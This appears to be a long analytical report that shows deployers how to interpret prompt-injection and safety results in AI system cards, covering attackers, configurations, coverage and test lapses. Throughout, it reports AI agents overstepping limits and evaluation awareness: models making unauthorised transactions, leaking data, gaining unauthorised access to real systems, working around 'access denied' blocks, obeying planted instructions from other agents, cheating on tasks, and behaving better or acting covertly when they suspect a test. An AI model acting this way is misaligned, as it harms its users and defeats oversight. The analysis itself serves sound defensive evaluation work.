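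Nearly every model got full marks on the Connectors test, so it had little left to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August versions of that model, reports a score of 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and scores of 0.998, 1.000 and 0.998 for three earlier models. OpenAI was right to drop the test, because a column of perfect scores looks like evidence that the problem has gone away. A month later, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against a model of the same name in 27.0% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark. The versions may have differed, but the more likely explanation is that the Connectors test used known attacks and Gray Swan's were harder.

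Retiring a test, however, interrupts the record of results. Suppose a bank's purchasing rules had required any agent to score at least 0.998 on Connectors. From September, the bank would have had no new score to check and no formula for converting the old threshold into a Gray Swan success rate. Even when a test keeps its name, its contents may change. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for an earlier model called Mythos Preview, reports one successful attack in 148 browser scenarios. The Decoder reported that Anthropic found none in 129 for Claude Opus 5. The drop from 0.68% to zero does not establish progress, because the set of scenarios had changed and a single success is too few to show a trend.

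AI developers can make results comparable across models by running an older model on a new test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, which failed in 80.41% of the 148 browser scenarios without safeguards. Because the newer model faced the same scenarios, the comparison is good evidence of a very large improvement. OpenAI likewise tested GPT-5.6 Sol alongside Astra against Gray Swan's attacks.

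The overlap usually covers only a model or two, so a deployer can't chain the comparisons back very far. OpenAI also cautions that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those first released, and that readers should generally not compare scores across cards. It is therefore safer for a deployer to compare models within a card rather than between cards, and to keep a copy of the card that supported a purchase.

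Outside benchmarks can last longer than a developer's own and can cover several companies' models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 described the model's attack success rate on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark as the lowest yet seen, but Claude Opus 5 later scored lower. The Decoder gives the attack success rates within 15 attempts as 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 and differs mainly in its safeguards, scored 2.8%. Since two versions of one model can differ by 0.2 percentage points, a gap that size between rival models is weak evidence that one is more secure.

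The 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and the 8.5% for OpenAI's Astra can be compared fairly only if both companies used the same selection of attacks and comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it used attacks from Gray Swan's contests of early 2026 and tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Gray Swan keeps collecting new attacks, so results reported under the same benchmark name may be based on different attacks.

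### Corrections and additions after release

A system card can change after the model goes on sale. OpenAI released the first GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), dated August 5, reported that the company had since added prompt-injection results to the card. The models failed rarely when attacks came directly through chat, and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. Deployers that built agents on the models in July had to choose them without the results for tools and outside content, which mattered most to them.

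The next day OpenAI published a separate card for the August versions, which it was putting into ChatGPT while the July versions stayed in its coding and work products. The new card's prompt-injection table has only one row, the Connectors test. Someone who read only this card would have seen a perfect score and missed the weakness with tools reported in the updated older card. Neither card is wrong, but the newer one is less informative about agents.

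The GPT-6 Astra card records later changes better because it opens with a dated change log. On September 9, six days after publication, OpenAI explained which of its alignment tests it had built after training and removed a chart it considered confusing. (Alignment tests check whether a model breaks rules or deceives people on its own, without an attacker.) On September 22, it corrected several health scores because it had misconfigured the original test, and added results for GPT-6 Sol and another smaller model. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

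In one of the September 9 additions, OpenAI warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is worth copying elsewhere, and OpenAI had good reason to add it, because Astra had several perfect results. In one test, which OpenAI based on a real incident, the model had to attempt extremely hard hacking exercises while an improper shortcut was available. Astra never tried the shortcut, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt in 55.4% of cases. OpenAI notes that the test covered two planted targets in unusual conditions, so it gives limited evidence about other tasks.

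OpenAI gives the warning in the alignment section but does not repeat it in the section on prompt injection, where it applies equally. Anthropic's result of zero failures in 129 browser scenarios is impressive, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of around 2%, and it covers only the attacks and websites in those scenarios. A system card that reports a zero should put the warning next to it, because a deployer looking up one figure may never read the alignment section.

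OpenAI tells readers to weigh the absence of failures alongside evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic raises the same concern in its card for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, the model's internal state suggested that it recognised a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Cheema credits Anthropic with measuring this but objects that the card gives little idea of how, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour. Those audits concern alignment, so the same share may not apply to injection tests. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is, and a deployer needs some estimate of how much.

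Deployers have to follow updates across several documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a second update for Luna on October 29, and a GPT-6.1 model that appears as an addendum to the Astra card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has its own change log. Later models can also be less robust. According to Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse and adjusted the models' refusals for high-risk requests in response. A deployer that upgrades automatically should check for such regressions before the new version reaches its customers.

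### What independent surveys have counted

The large developers' cards may give too favourable an impression of the market as a whole. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by researchers at several universities including MIT and Cambridge, recorded 45 items of information on each of 30 prominent agent products, using public documents and giving the companies a chance to comment. The researchers found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents that could act most autonomously, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

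All four come from companies that also train the underlying model. Most of the other agents run on models from the same few companies, so their makers could point to a system card, but not to one that reports tests of their own tools and safeguards. The counts may miss tests whose results companies don't publish, or share only with large customers under a confidentiality agreement. They still show what a smaller deployer, without the bargaining power to get a private briefing, can expect to find.

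The first edition, covering 67 agents in use by the end of 2024, found published safety policies for about a fifth and outside safety evaluations for fewer than a tenth. The later edition found some information on outside testing for 7 of 30 agents. This does not prove improvement, because the later edition covered a smaller group of better-known products, which would be expected to disclose more. Scores on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models, are also hard to compare across years. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the 2025 edition used revised indicators, so some of the fall may come from a stricter test.

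### Whose agent does the card describe?

Critics object that system cards mostly describe the developer's own products. The Decoder summarized the Opus 5 results as showing that the model is nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software. But a deployer that uses the same model through an API chooses its own tools, writes its own instructions and may leave out Anthropic's filters.

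A product can behave quite differently from the bare model inside it, as comparisons by Anthropic and OpenAI show. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds safety instructions, than through the interface without them. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces, with email, browsers and sales software, and counted unintended outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases without OpenAI's policy on asking for confirmation, and in 7.4% with it. For Astra the gap was much smaller, 6.8% against 4.3%. OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users, but a deployer writing its own instructions might not know to include one. Neither company's comparison measured prompt injection.

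Developers can reply that nobody could test every agent their customers might build. An agent with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible tool combinations, and differences in instructions add many more configurations. If developers were required to test them all, they would either fail to do so or stop offering models to other businesses.

The reply is sound, but few deployers need to make the demand it addresses. A developer can help deployers whose agents it will never see by reporting results for each surface separately, with and without its own safeguards, and by listing every instruction and filter active during the test. It can also release some of the test scenarios for deployers to run on their own agents. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 already gave separate results for some surfaces, with and without safeguards, so it is hard to argue that doing so is impractical. The law firm could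 then use the computer-use figure without safeguards as a cautious starting point for an agent that fills in court forms, but it would still have to test the connection to its client files itself.

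## Stating which system was assessed and when the result lapses

An attack success rate applies to one configuration of an agent, on the dates of the test. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that an agent's risks arise from how its model, tools, memory and data interact. Testing the model alone therefore misses some risks, and finding them requires testing the model again inside the workflow that will use it. If the law firm connects its agent to a new document store or changes how long the model reasons before acting, the agent may no longer be the one the developer tested.

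A deployer needs to be able to compare its own agent with the tested one and to know which later changes would make the result out of date.

### The configuration record

The assessor can meet the first need with a configuration record, a list of the facts that identify the tested system.

| Item | What to record | Why it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier and snapshot, and any fallback model | Retraining can alter any behaviour, and a fallback model may be weaker |
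| Reasoning setting | Whether the model reasons before acting, and how much | Reasoning makes some models easier to hijack and others harder |
| System prompt | The standing instructions, or a version number if they are confidential | They affect how the model treats what it reads and when it asks for confirmation |
| Tools | Every tool and its version | A tool can bring in an attacker's text or carry out an attacker's wishes |
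| Permissions | Accounts, folders and spending limits | Some attacks need a permission to succeed, and permissions limit the damage |
| Memory | Empty, preloaded or carried over between tasks | A planted instruction may take effect in a later session |
| Data sources | Inboxes, websites and databases, and who can write to them | An attacker needs somewhere to plant text |
| Safeguards | Name, version, settings, and whether on or off | They can stop nearly every attack or hardly any |
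| Human approvals | Which actions need approval, and how the test simulated the approver | A simulated approver may be more alert than a busy employee |

The system prompt can substantially change how a model behaves. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately in 60% of them through the API without a system prompt, and in 94% on claude.ai with the default system prompt. The margins of error are wide (14 and 7 percentage points), and these were not injection tests, but both used the same underlying model.

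One product name can also cover two models. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Anthropic kept this fallback in its prompt-injection tests because users would encounter it. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in those tests ran on the fallback model. A deployer who knew only the name "Fable 5.1" would have looked for the weakness in the wrong model.

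Dates need the same care. The independent evaluator METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research on November 9, the day Anthropic released the model. The findings date from September 23 and concern an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved during development. Four days before the release, METR had published a broader assessment, based on much more internal information, where it called the same snapshot "Model 3 Early". METR explains this, but a reader who saw only the publication date and the product name would assume that METR had tested the released model.

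The assessor should fill in the record from the test's logs, because the test plan may be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of tests that also had internet access, including the test in which the fourth incident occurred. A record based on the plan would have listed "no internet access" for all of these tests.

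### How settings changed the browser results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives injection results for several models with "thinking" (reasoning before acting) on and off. The browser test used 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, with attacks by professional red-teamers and ten attempts per environment. The coding and computer-use tests used an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards. Because the attacks differed between tests, the useful comparison is between thinking on and off within the same test.

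| Model | Thinking | Browser | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | On | 31.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.8% | 17.44% | 6.21% |
| Opus 5 | On | 3.70% | 0.56% | 0.54% |
| Opus 5 | Off | 4.30% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.93% | 0.31% | 2.25% |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 1.01% | 0.29% | 6.04% |

Thinking made Opus 4.8 much easier to hijack in the browser but much harder to hijack in coding. It made Sonnet 5 harder to hijack in computer use and made little difference to Opus 5 anywhere. A deployer can't predict whether thinking will make its own agent easier or harder to hijack, so if a disclosure gives a figure for only one reasoning setting, the deployer should not assume that it holds for the other.

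Safeguards had a larger effect. Anthropic's strongest set, "auto mode", combines probes that look for injected instructions in incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.08% of browser attempts, or about one in 1,290, with thinking on or off. On this test, a business that moved from Opus 4.8 with auto mode to Opus 5 without these safeguards would have made its agent more than 40 times easier to hijack.

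The assessment should identify which version of the safeguards was tested, because "Opus 4.5 with safeguards" could describe two systems with different attack success rates. In an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment against Claude Opus 4.5. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

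A safeguard's benefit also varies with the task. Probes alone cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 with thinking by about 70% in coding, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but by less than 30% in computer use, from 7.14% to 5.11%. An assessor therefore can't apply the reduction measured in one setting to another.

### What the safeguarded figure means for a deployer using the bare model

If the law firm builds its own browser agent by calling Opus 4.8 directly, without auto mode, it can't claim the 0.08% figure. That figure is still a good reason to add checks on both incoming content and outgoing actions, since the combination stopped almost every attack in the test. But it doesn't measure how well the firm's own checks would work, and the Chrome results suggest that weak ones might achieve very little.

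The figure without safeguards is a better starting point, but a deployer's own rate could be higher or lower. Anthropic measured the figure inside Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, and other firms will write their own instructions and connect their own tools. Anthropic also chose environments where the model would always see the attack. In real use, most tasks may contain no attack, so attacks would succeed in a smaller share of all tasks. An attacker who keeps trying, however, is more likely to succeed than one who tries once. Against Opus 5 with thinking, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, but at least one of the ten attempts worked in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%.

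Even for a Cowork customer, neither of the card's two browser figures applies if auto mode is off. Cowork always runs probes, which Anthropic removed to measure the model without safeguards, so this customer's configuration falls between the two that Anthropic tested.

Some deployers can't reproduce the developer's test. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, some of the card's headline results depend on configurations that are not available through public APIs. The configuration record should mark these configurations so that deployers don't waste time trying to reproduce scores they can't match.

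### When the model suspects a test

A test result is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside the test. This is less certain when the model can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Whether the result applies therefore depends on evaluation awareness as well as on the safeguard settings.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity as well as in its writing. As cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. Awareness counted as affecting a choice if the score was 6 or more, which was the case for 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, both from September. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation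 that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Those shares don't measure how suspicion affects behaviour, which is cheema's objection to the card. A suspicious model may be more careful, or it may follow an injected instruction because nothing real seems to be at stake, so a deployer can't tell whether to adjust the attack success rate up or down.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task that tempted models to cheat. When a sentence was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The finding is relevant to Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different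 safeguards. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has found an effect in the same direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced it. But models that recognise a test can still act covertly. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned Apollo by name in its reasoning, described the scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", and took covert actions anyway.

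None of these experiments measured prompt injection, but an assessor could adapt peralice's method with little extra work by running the same injection scenarios with and without a sentence announcing a test, then reporting both rates. The difference might well understate the effect of test awareness, since a model can suspect a test that nobody has announced. Scenarios built from copies of the deployer's real emails and webpages should be harder to recognise as tests. An assessor that has done neither should state that it assumes the agent behaves in use as it did in the test.

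### What ends a result's validity

Some changes to an agent need only a regression test, which repeats the original scenarios and attacks to check whether anything has got worse. Others need a new assessment, in which the assessor reviews the threats, writes scenarios for whatever has changed and has an adaptive attacker search for failures again. A regression test needs few resources and can run automatically, but it can only find failures that the original scenarios and attacks expose.

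| Trigger | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Model update | Regression test before switching, then a new assessment |
| New tool or data source | New assessment of the routes and actions it adds, alone and combined with existing tools; regression test for everything else |
| Wider permissions | Regression test if the agent can do more of the same; new assessment if it can do something new |
| Disabled safeguard | Use the result without that safeguard, or commission a new assessment if there is none |
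| New class of attack | New assessment limited to that class |
| Fixed date | Regression test for one short extension, then a new assessment |

Attacks designed for an old model can make a new one look safer than it is. In Anthropic's coding test, the automated attacker learned on earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it against the newest ones in the same scenarios. This may partly explain the low attack success rates for Opus 5, and a new attacker might do better. An update can also improve one kind of security and weaken another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A deployer that reran only its injection tests would have missed the low refusal rate.

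If the law firm raises its agent's payment limit from $100 to $10,000, a regression test may be enough to confirm the attack success rate, but the firm has to reconsider whether it can accept that rate. If the agent could previously only draft payments and can now send them, the assessor needs new scenarios in which the attacker's goal is to move money.

Staff sometimes have good reason to disable a safeguard. According to paddo, Anthropic's own comparison shows that cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on the Terminal-Bench benchmark by about five percentage points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. An employee whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked may switch off a filter without knowing that the agent's test result depended on it. The result for the safeguarded agent lapses at that moment, so whoever controls the setting should have the configuration record. Replacing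 a safeguard with a newer version needs at least a regression test, because the new version may miss attacks that the old one caught.

If a new class of attack appears but the agent hasn't changed, the old result still holds for the attacks it covered. The deployer should treat the new class as an untested threat, and may want to restrict the affected tool until someone tests the agent against that class.

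A fixed expiry date guards against changes that nobody noticed. The 12-month interval in the card industry's penetration-testing rules looks too long for agents, given that Anthropic released the first Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, their successors on September 1 and the next versions on November 9. Any interval is partly arbitrary, but six months seems a sensible maximum for an agent that reads content from strangers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further and argues for relying less on tests before deployment and more on live monitoring and recurrent authorisation. The paper is about loss of control, but its argument applies here too, because monitoring can reveal a problem months before a result expires. Monitoring can't replace testing, since a deployer may not notice a successful attack.

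A deployer might make ten minor changes to a system prompt, each of which passes its regression test, and end up with instructions very different from the tested ones. The deployer should therefore compare each new configuration with the one in the original record as well as with the previous one. An agent's memory changes even when nobody edits it, so an assessor who tests an agent with an empty memory should say how long the deployer can let it fill before the result lapses.

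### When a supplier changes the model silently

A model supplier can alter an agent's behaviour without changing the model's name, and deployers can't respond to changes they don't know about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated June 9, originally described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to build competing frontier models, and said they "will not be visible to the user". Two days later Anthropic updated the card to describe a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model. Few deployers build frontier models, but a supplier could use either method for any kind of request, and an agent's test results might then suddenly stop applying.

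Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* records that access to both models stopped on June 12, following a US export-control directive. A business that had built an agent on either one had to switch models or stop using the agent. When Fable 5 returned in July, users complained that it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm showed within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was silently routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

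Suppliers should send a notice to a named contact at each deployer whenever they change the weights, the safeguards, the default instructions or the fallback model, because a changelog helps only if the deployer knows when to read it. The notice should give the old and new version identifiers, the date of the change, how long the old version will remain available, and which published test results no longer apply. For a planned change, it should arrive early enough for the deployer to run a regression test, perhaps two to four weeks ahead.

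A supplier may have to fix a dangerous flaw at once, and advance notice could tip off attackers. In that case, the supplier can make the change first and notify deployers the same day, leaving out the details of the attack, so that deployers still learn that their last result has lapsed.

Where the supplier offers fixed model versions, a deployer can also choose one instead of a name that always points to the latest release, and log the version that handles each request. The supplier's safeguards may still change, so the deployer should also run a small set of ordinary tasks and known attacks every day. If the results change suddenly and the deployer has changed nothing on its own side, it has reason to ask the supplier what happened and to run the full regression test.

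## Listing the threats that were tested and those that were not

A deployer can learn from the configuration record which agent the assessor tested, but not what the assessor tried to make it do. The law firm could match every item in the record and still not know how the agent handles attacks hidden in scanned documents, because nobody attempted one. A coverage table lists the threats to the agent, how thoroughly the assessor tested each one, and the reason for any gap.

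### Building the table from a public threat list

An assessor who lists threats from memory will mostly recall the ones they tested, so it is better to start from a public list. Three suit agents. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, names ten broad risks, starting with goal hijacking and ending with rogue agents. ATLAS, a catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE, is far more detailed and groups attackers' techniques by their purpose in an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the model's life. It includes attacks on training data, which tests of a finished agent can easily miss.

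OWASP's list is the best starting point. It is short, with only ten rows. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy deal with attackers, so neither has an obvious place for an agent that deletes the wrong folder without being attacked. After starting with OWASP's list, the assessor can use ATLAS to split a broad row into techniques, and NIST's taxonomy to look for attackers' goals and kinds of access that the rows leave out.

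Each row gets one of four labels. "Tested" means the assessor tried the threat on every relevant route in the configuration record, with a stated budget and, if the threat involves an attacker, an adaptive attacker. It doesn't mean the agent resisted, so the result needs its own column or page. "Partly tested" covers less complete testing, such as using only fixed attacks or trying one route out of three. "Untested" means a usable method exists but nobody applied it. "Not testable with current methods" means no available test would give the deployer much information, however large the budget.

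The table below is an invented example for the law firm's agent, which reads email, searches client files and fills in court forms. It follows OWASP's ten risks but splits the last one, rogue agents, into two rows.

| Threat | Source of harm | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking through planted text | Attacker | Partly tested | Adaptive attacker used emails and webpages in English, but no images or scanned documents |
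| Misuse of the agent's tools | Attacker or agent | Partly tested | Scenarios covered each tool alone, and only two combined them |
| Abuse of accounts and privileges | Attacker | Tested | Assessor sent forged tool calls to the access controls from every type of account |
| Tampered connectors or other supplied parts | Attacker | Untested | Assessor used the suppliers' parts as delivered |
| Running an attacker's code | Attacker | Tested | Assessor tried to run code through every tool, including the file converter |
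| Poisoned memory | Attacker | Untested | Every scenario began with an empty memory |
| Hostile messages from other agents | Attacker | Untested | The firm had not yet connected the court's scheduling agent |
| Failures that spread between organisations' agents | Attacker or agent | Not testable | Nobody may attack the other organisations' agents, and a simulation would have to guess how they behave |
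| Misleading the lawyer who approves an action | Attacker or agent | Partly tested | Assessor checked whether summaries hid harmful actions, but did not observe lawyers deciding |
| Harmful mistakes during ordinary tasks | Agent | Partly tested | Sixty tasks had ambiguous instructions, but none took longer than an hour |
| Misconduct that the agent hides from testers | Agent | Not testable | A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them |

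The reason a threat was not tested is more useful to the firm than the label "untested", because the firm's response depends on it. If memory was not tested because every scenario started with an empty one, the firm can remove the threat by switching memory off. If the assessor ran out of time, the firm can pay for another week of testing. If nobody can test the threat, the firm has to limit the possible damage, for instance by keeping the agent away from the files of its most sensitive clients.

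Partial coverage needs a label, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. The only injection result for the August version is a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's Connectors test. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports the same score for the earlier version, but also reports 0.910 for search and function-calling, where the attacks had largely the same format but were stronger. If OpenAI had listed injections for the August version in a table as "partly tested: known attacks through connectors only", few readers would have taken the 1.000 for a result about injections in general.

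The list should also record as untested any attacks that the attacker's built-in limits rule out. For example, GPT-Red can't split an attack between an email and a calendar entry, so any assessment that relies on it alone leaves such attacks untested.

Untested threats belong in the table because a deployer can't cover a gap it doesn't know about. Developers may worry that listing them shows attackers where to look, but the rows come from public lists that attackers can read too, and the table doesn't need to include a working attack.

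### Hijacking and unprompted harm need separate evidence

The table has a column for the source of harm because hardening usually addresses only one source. When a developer trains an agent against prompt injection, the agent learns to ignore planted instructions and finish the user's task. Suppose the law firm has two clients with similar names, and the agent sends one client's contract to the other. The agent made this mistake while doing the user's task, without any planted instructions. Its training against injections gave it no practice at avoiding such mistakes, so its resistance to injections is no evidence of how often they will happen.

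A model can become more resistant to prompt injection while becoming more likely to exceed what the user intended. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's most robust model against prompt injection when it came out in July 2026. In agentic coding tests, however, OpenAI found that it went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, sometimes by taking actions nobody had asked for, although the rates were low.

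GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts, but OpenAI had also trained it specifically to be careful with consequential actions. In simulated workplaces without an attacker, OpenAI recorded a harmful outcome in 3.4% of Astra's runs, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra leaked data in 4.3% of the relevant cases without OpenAI's confirmation policy and 4.5% with it, so the policy did not reduce leaks. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and files that were easy to confuse, so the rates will be lower in ordinary use. Even so, a deployer that had read only about Astra's 0.21% failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect injections would not have known that the agent might leak data without an attacker.

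In another test, an obstacle such as an "access denied" error blocked the agent. Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. The law firm may well have set up such an obstacle to keep the agent out of certain client files.

Some threats are hard to classify as tested or untested. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with a simulated message board where other agents had apparently left instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, and Astra in none. OpenAI reports this as a test of alignment, but a deployer could equally call it an indirect injection, because the agent obeyed text that a stranger could have written. Sol had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. OpenAI revised the message-board test repeatedly to bring out the behavior, so 52% is not a typical rate.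 The result is still good evidence that an agent that resists injections through familiar routes may not resist them through an unfamiliar one, which justifies giving messages from other agents their own row.

### Scores against the attacker used in training

Automated hardening can also bias the test results, because the developer often tests the agent with the same attacker used to train it. The attacker's success rate falls partly because the agent has become better at ignoring planted instructions of any kind, and partly because it has learned this attacker's habits. Only the first improvement protects the deployer against other attackers, and the developer can't tell from the success rate how much of the drop it accounts for.

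OpenAI's models are the best-documented case because they have been tested against both GPT-Red and attacks that Gray Swan collected in its public contests. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and 3.77% of its indirect ones. The indirect rate is about 75 times higher, and it is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' emails. The table sets the indirect results beside Gray Swan's. The smaller Gray Swan set, with 1,130 attacks, comes from Anthropic, which tested competitors' models along with its own. OpenAI reported the results on the larger set of 1,810.

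| Model | GPT-Red, share of queries | Gray Swan, 1 attempt, smaller set | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts, smaller set | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 3.1% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | No figure | 30.4% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | No figure | 43.9% | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | No figure | No figure | 8.5% |

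Most of the apparent sevenfold gap between outside attackers' success against Sol (27.0%) and that of OpenAI's own attacker (3.77%) comes from the number of attempts. The 27.0% figure is the success rate over 15 attempts, while the 3.77% figure counts single queries. With one attempt, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-Red's.

Comparing successive models on the same test gives better evidence of the bias. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, but its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. If that improvement had carried over fully to other attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol should have done much better than GPT-5.5 against Gray Swan's attacks. But within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 20.8% of cases and against Sol in 20.0%. Anthropic tested both models through their public endpoints,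 which may have had different safeguards, and this could have hidden some real improvement. Still, a deployer that upgraded because of the GPT-Red results got much less extra protection against these attacks than it would have expected.

Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did best against GPT-Red and worst against Gray Swan's attacks, while Sol did the reverse. The GPT-Red differences are small and come without confidence intervals, so they may be noise, but the Gray Swan differences are much larger. A deployer that chose Luna for its GPT-Red score would have a model on which Gray Swan's attacks succeeded more than twice as often as on Sol.

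Astra's results are more encouraging, since its success against Gray Swan's attacks shows that much of its resistance carries over. Its improvement over Sol was still much larger against GPT-Red than on Gray Swan's larger set. This time the number of attempts can't explain the whole difference, because with 15 independent attempts at a 0.21% chance each, at least one would succeed only about 3% of the time, far below 8.5%. The most likely explanation is that Astra had learned more about GPT-Red than about attackers in general, although differences between the scenarios may explain some of the gap.

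### What a fair comparison needs

To compare two attackers fairly, an assessor should run both against the same model snapshot, with the same reasoning setting and safeguards, in the same scenarios. Even the two Gray Swan results for Sol don't meet this standard. OpenAI's set added attacks from a later contest, and its figures for older models may come from updated versions, so the difference between 20.0% and 27.0% could come from the attacks, the model or both.

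A fair comparison also requires that both attackers get the same number of attempts, counted in the same way. OpenAI divides GPT-Red's successes by all the queries it makes to the defender. GPT-Red uses many of those queries to explore, and its early failures lower the average if they are counted. Gray Swan's benchmark gives the chance that at least one of a set number of attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviors the attackers targeted. The same percentage can therefore mean very different things. In a public contest in late 2025, 8.5% of individual attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. Astra's 8.5% is the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, which is a much better result for the defender.

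The definition of success has to match as well. In that contest, an attack usually counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. More attacks will count as successful against the same agent if the test doesn't require concealment.

Finally, the report should say where the attacks came from. Anthropic warns that its Gray Swan result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the others, because that model was one of the contest's targets, and attacks developed against a model naturally work well on it. Training on a contest's attacks can bias a score in the opposite direction. Gray Swan gives AI companies the attacks on their own models to help them improve those models. A developer that uses a Gray Swan score as outside evidence should therefore state whether its training data included any of those attacks or similar ones.

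### The case for automated attackers

GPT-Red is still a strong attacker. Wallace and colleagues ran it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the 2025 contest's scenarios, which were unlike those in its training. It succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In a separate trial of ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, a GPT-5.5 model not trained as an attacker matched GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red solved harder ones. An assessor who could use only one attacker would have good reason to choose something like GPT-Red over a small team of people.

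The 84% shows how well GPT-Red attacks a model that had not trained on its output. The bias appears once a newer model has trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A strong attacker gives the developer better training material, but it is still a poor way to test a model trained on its attacks.

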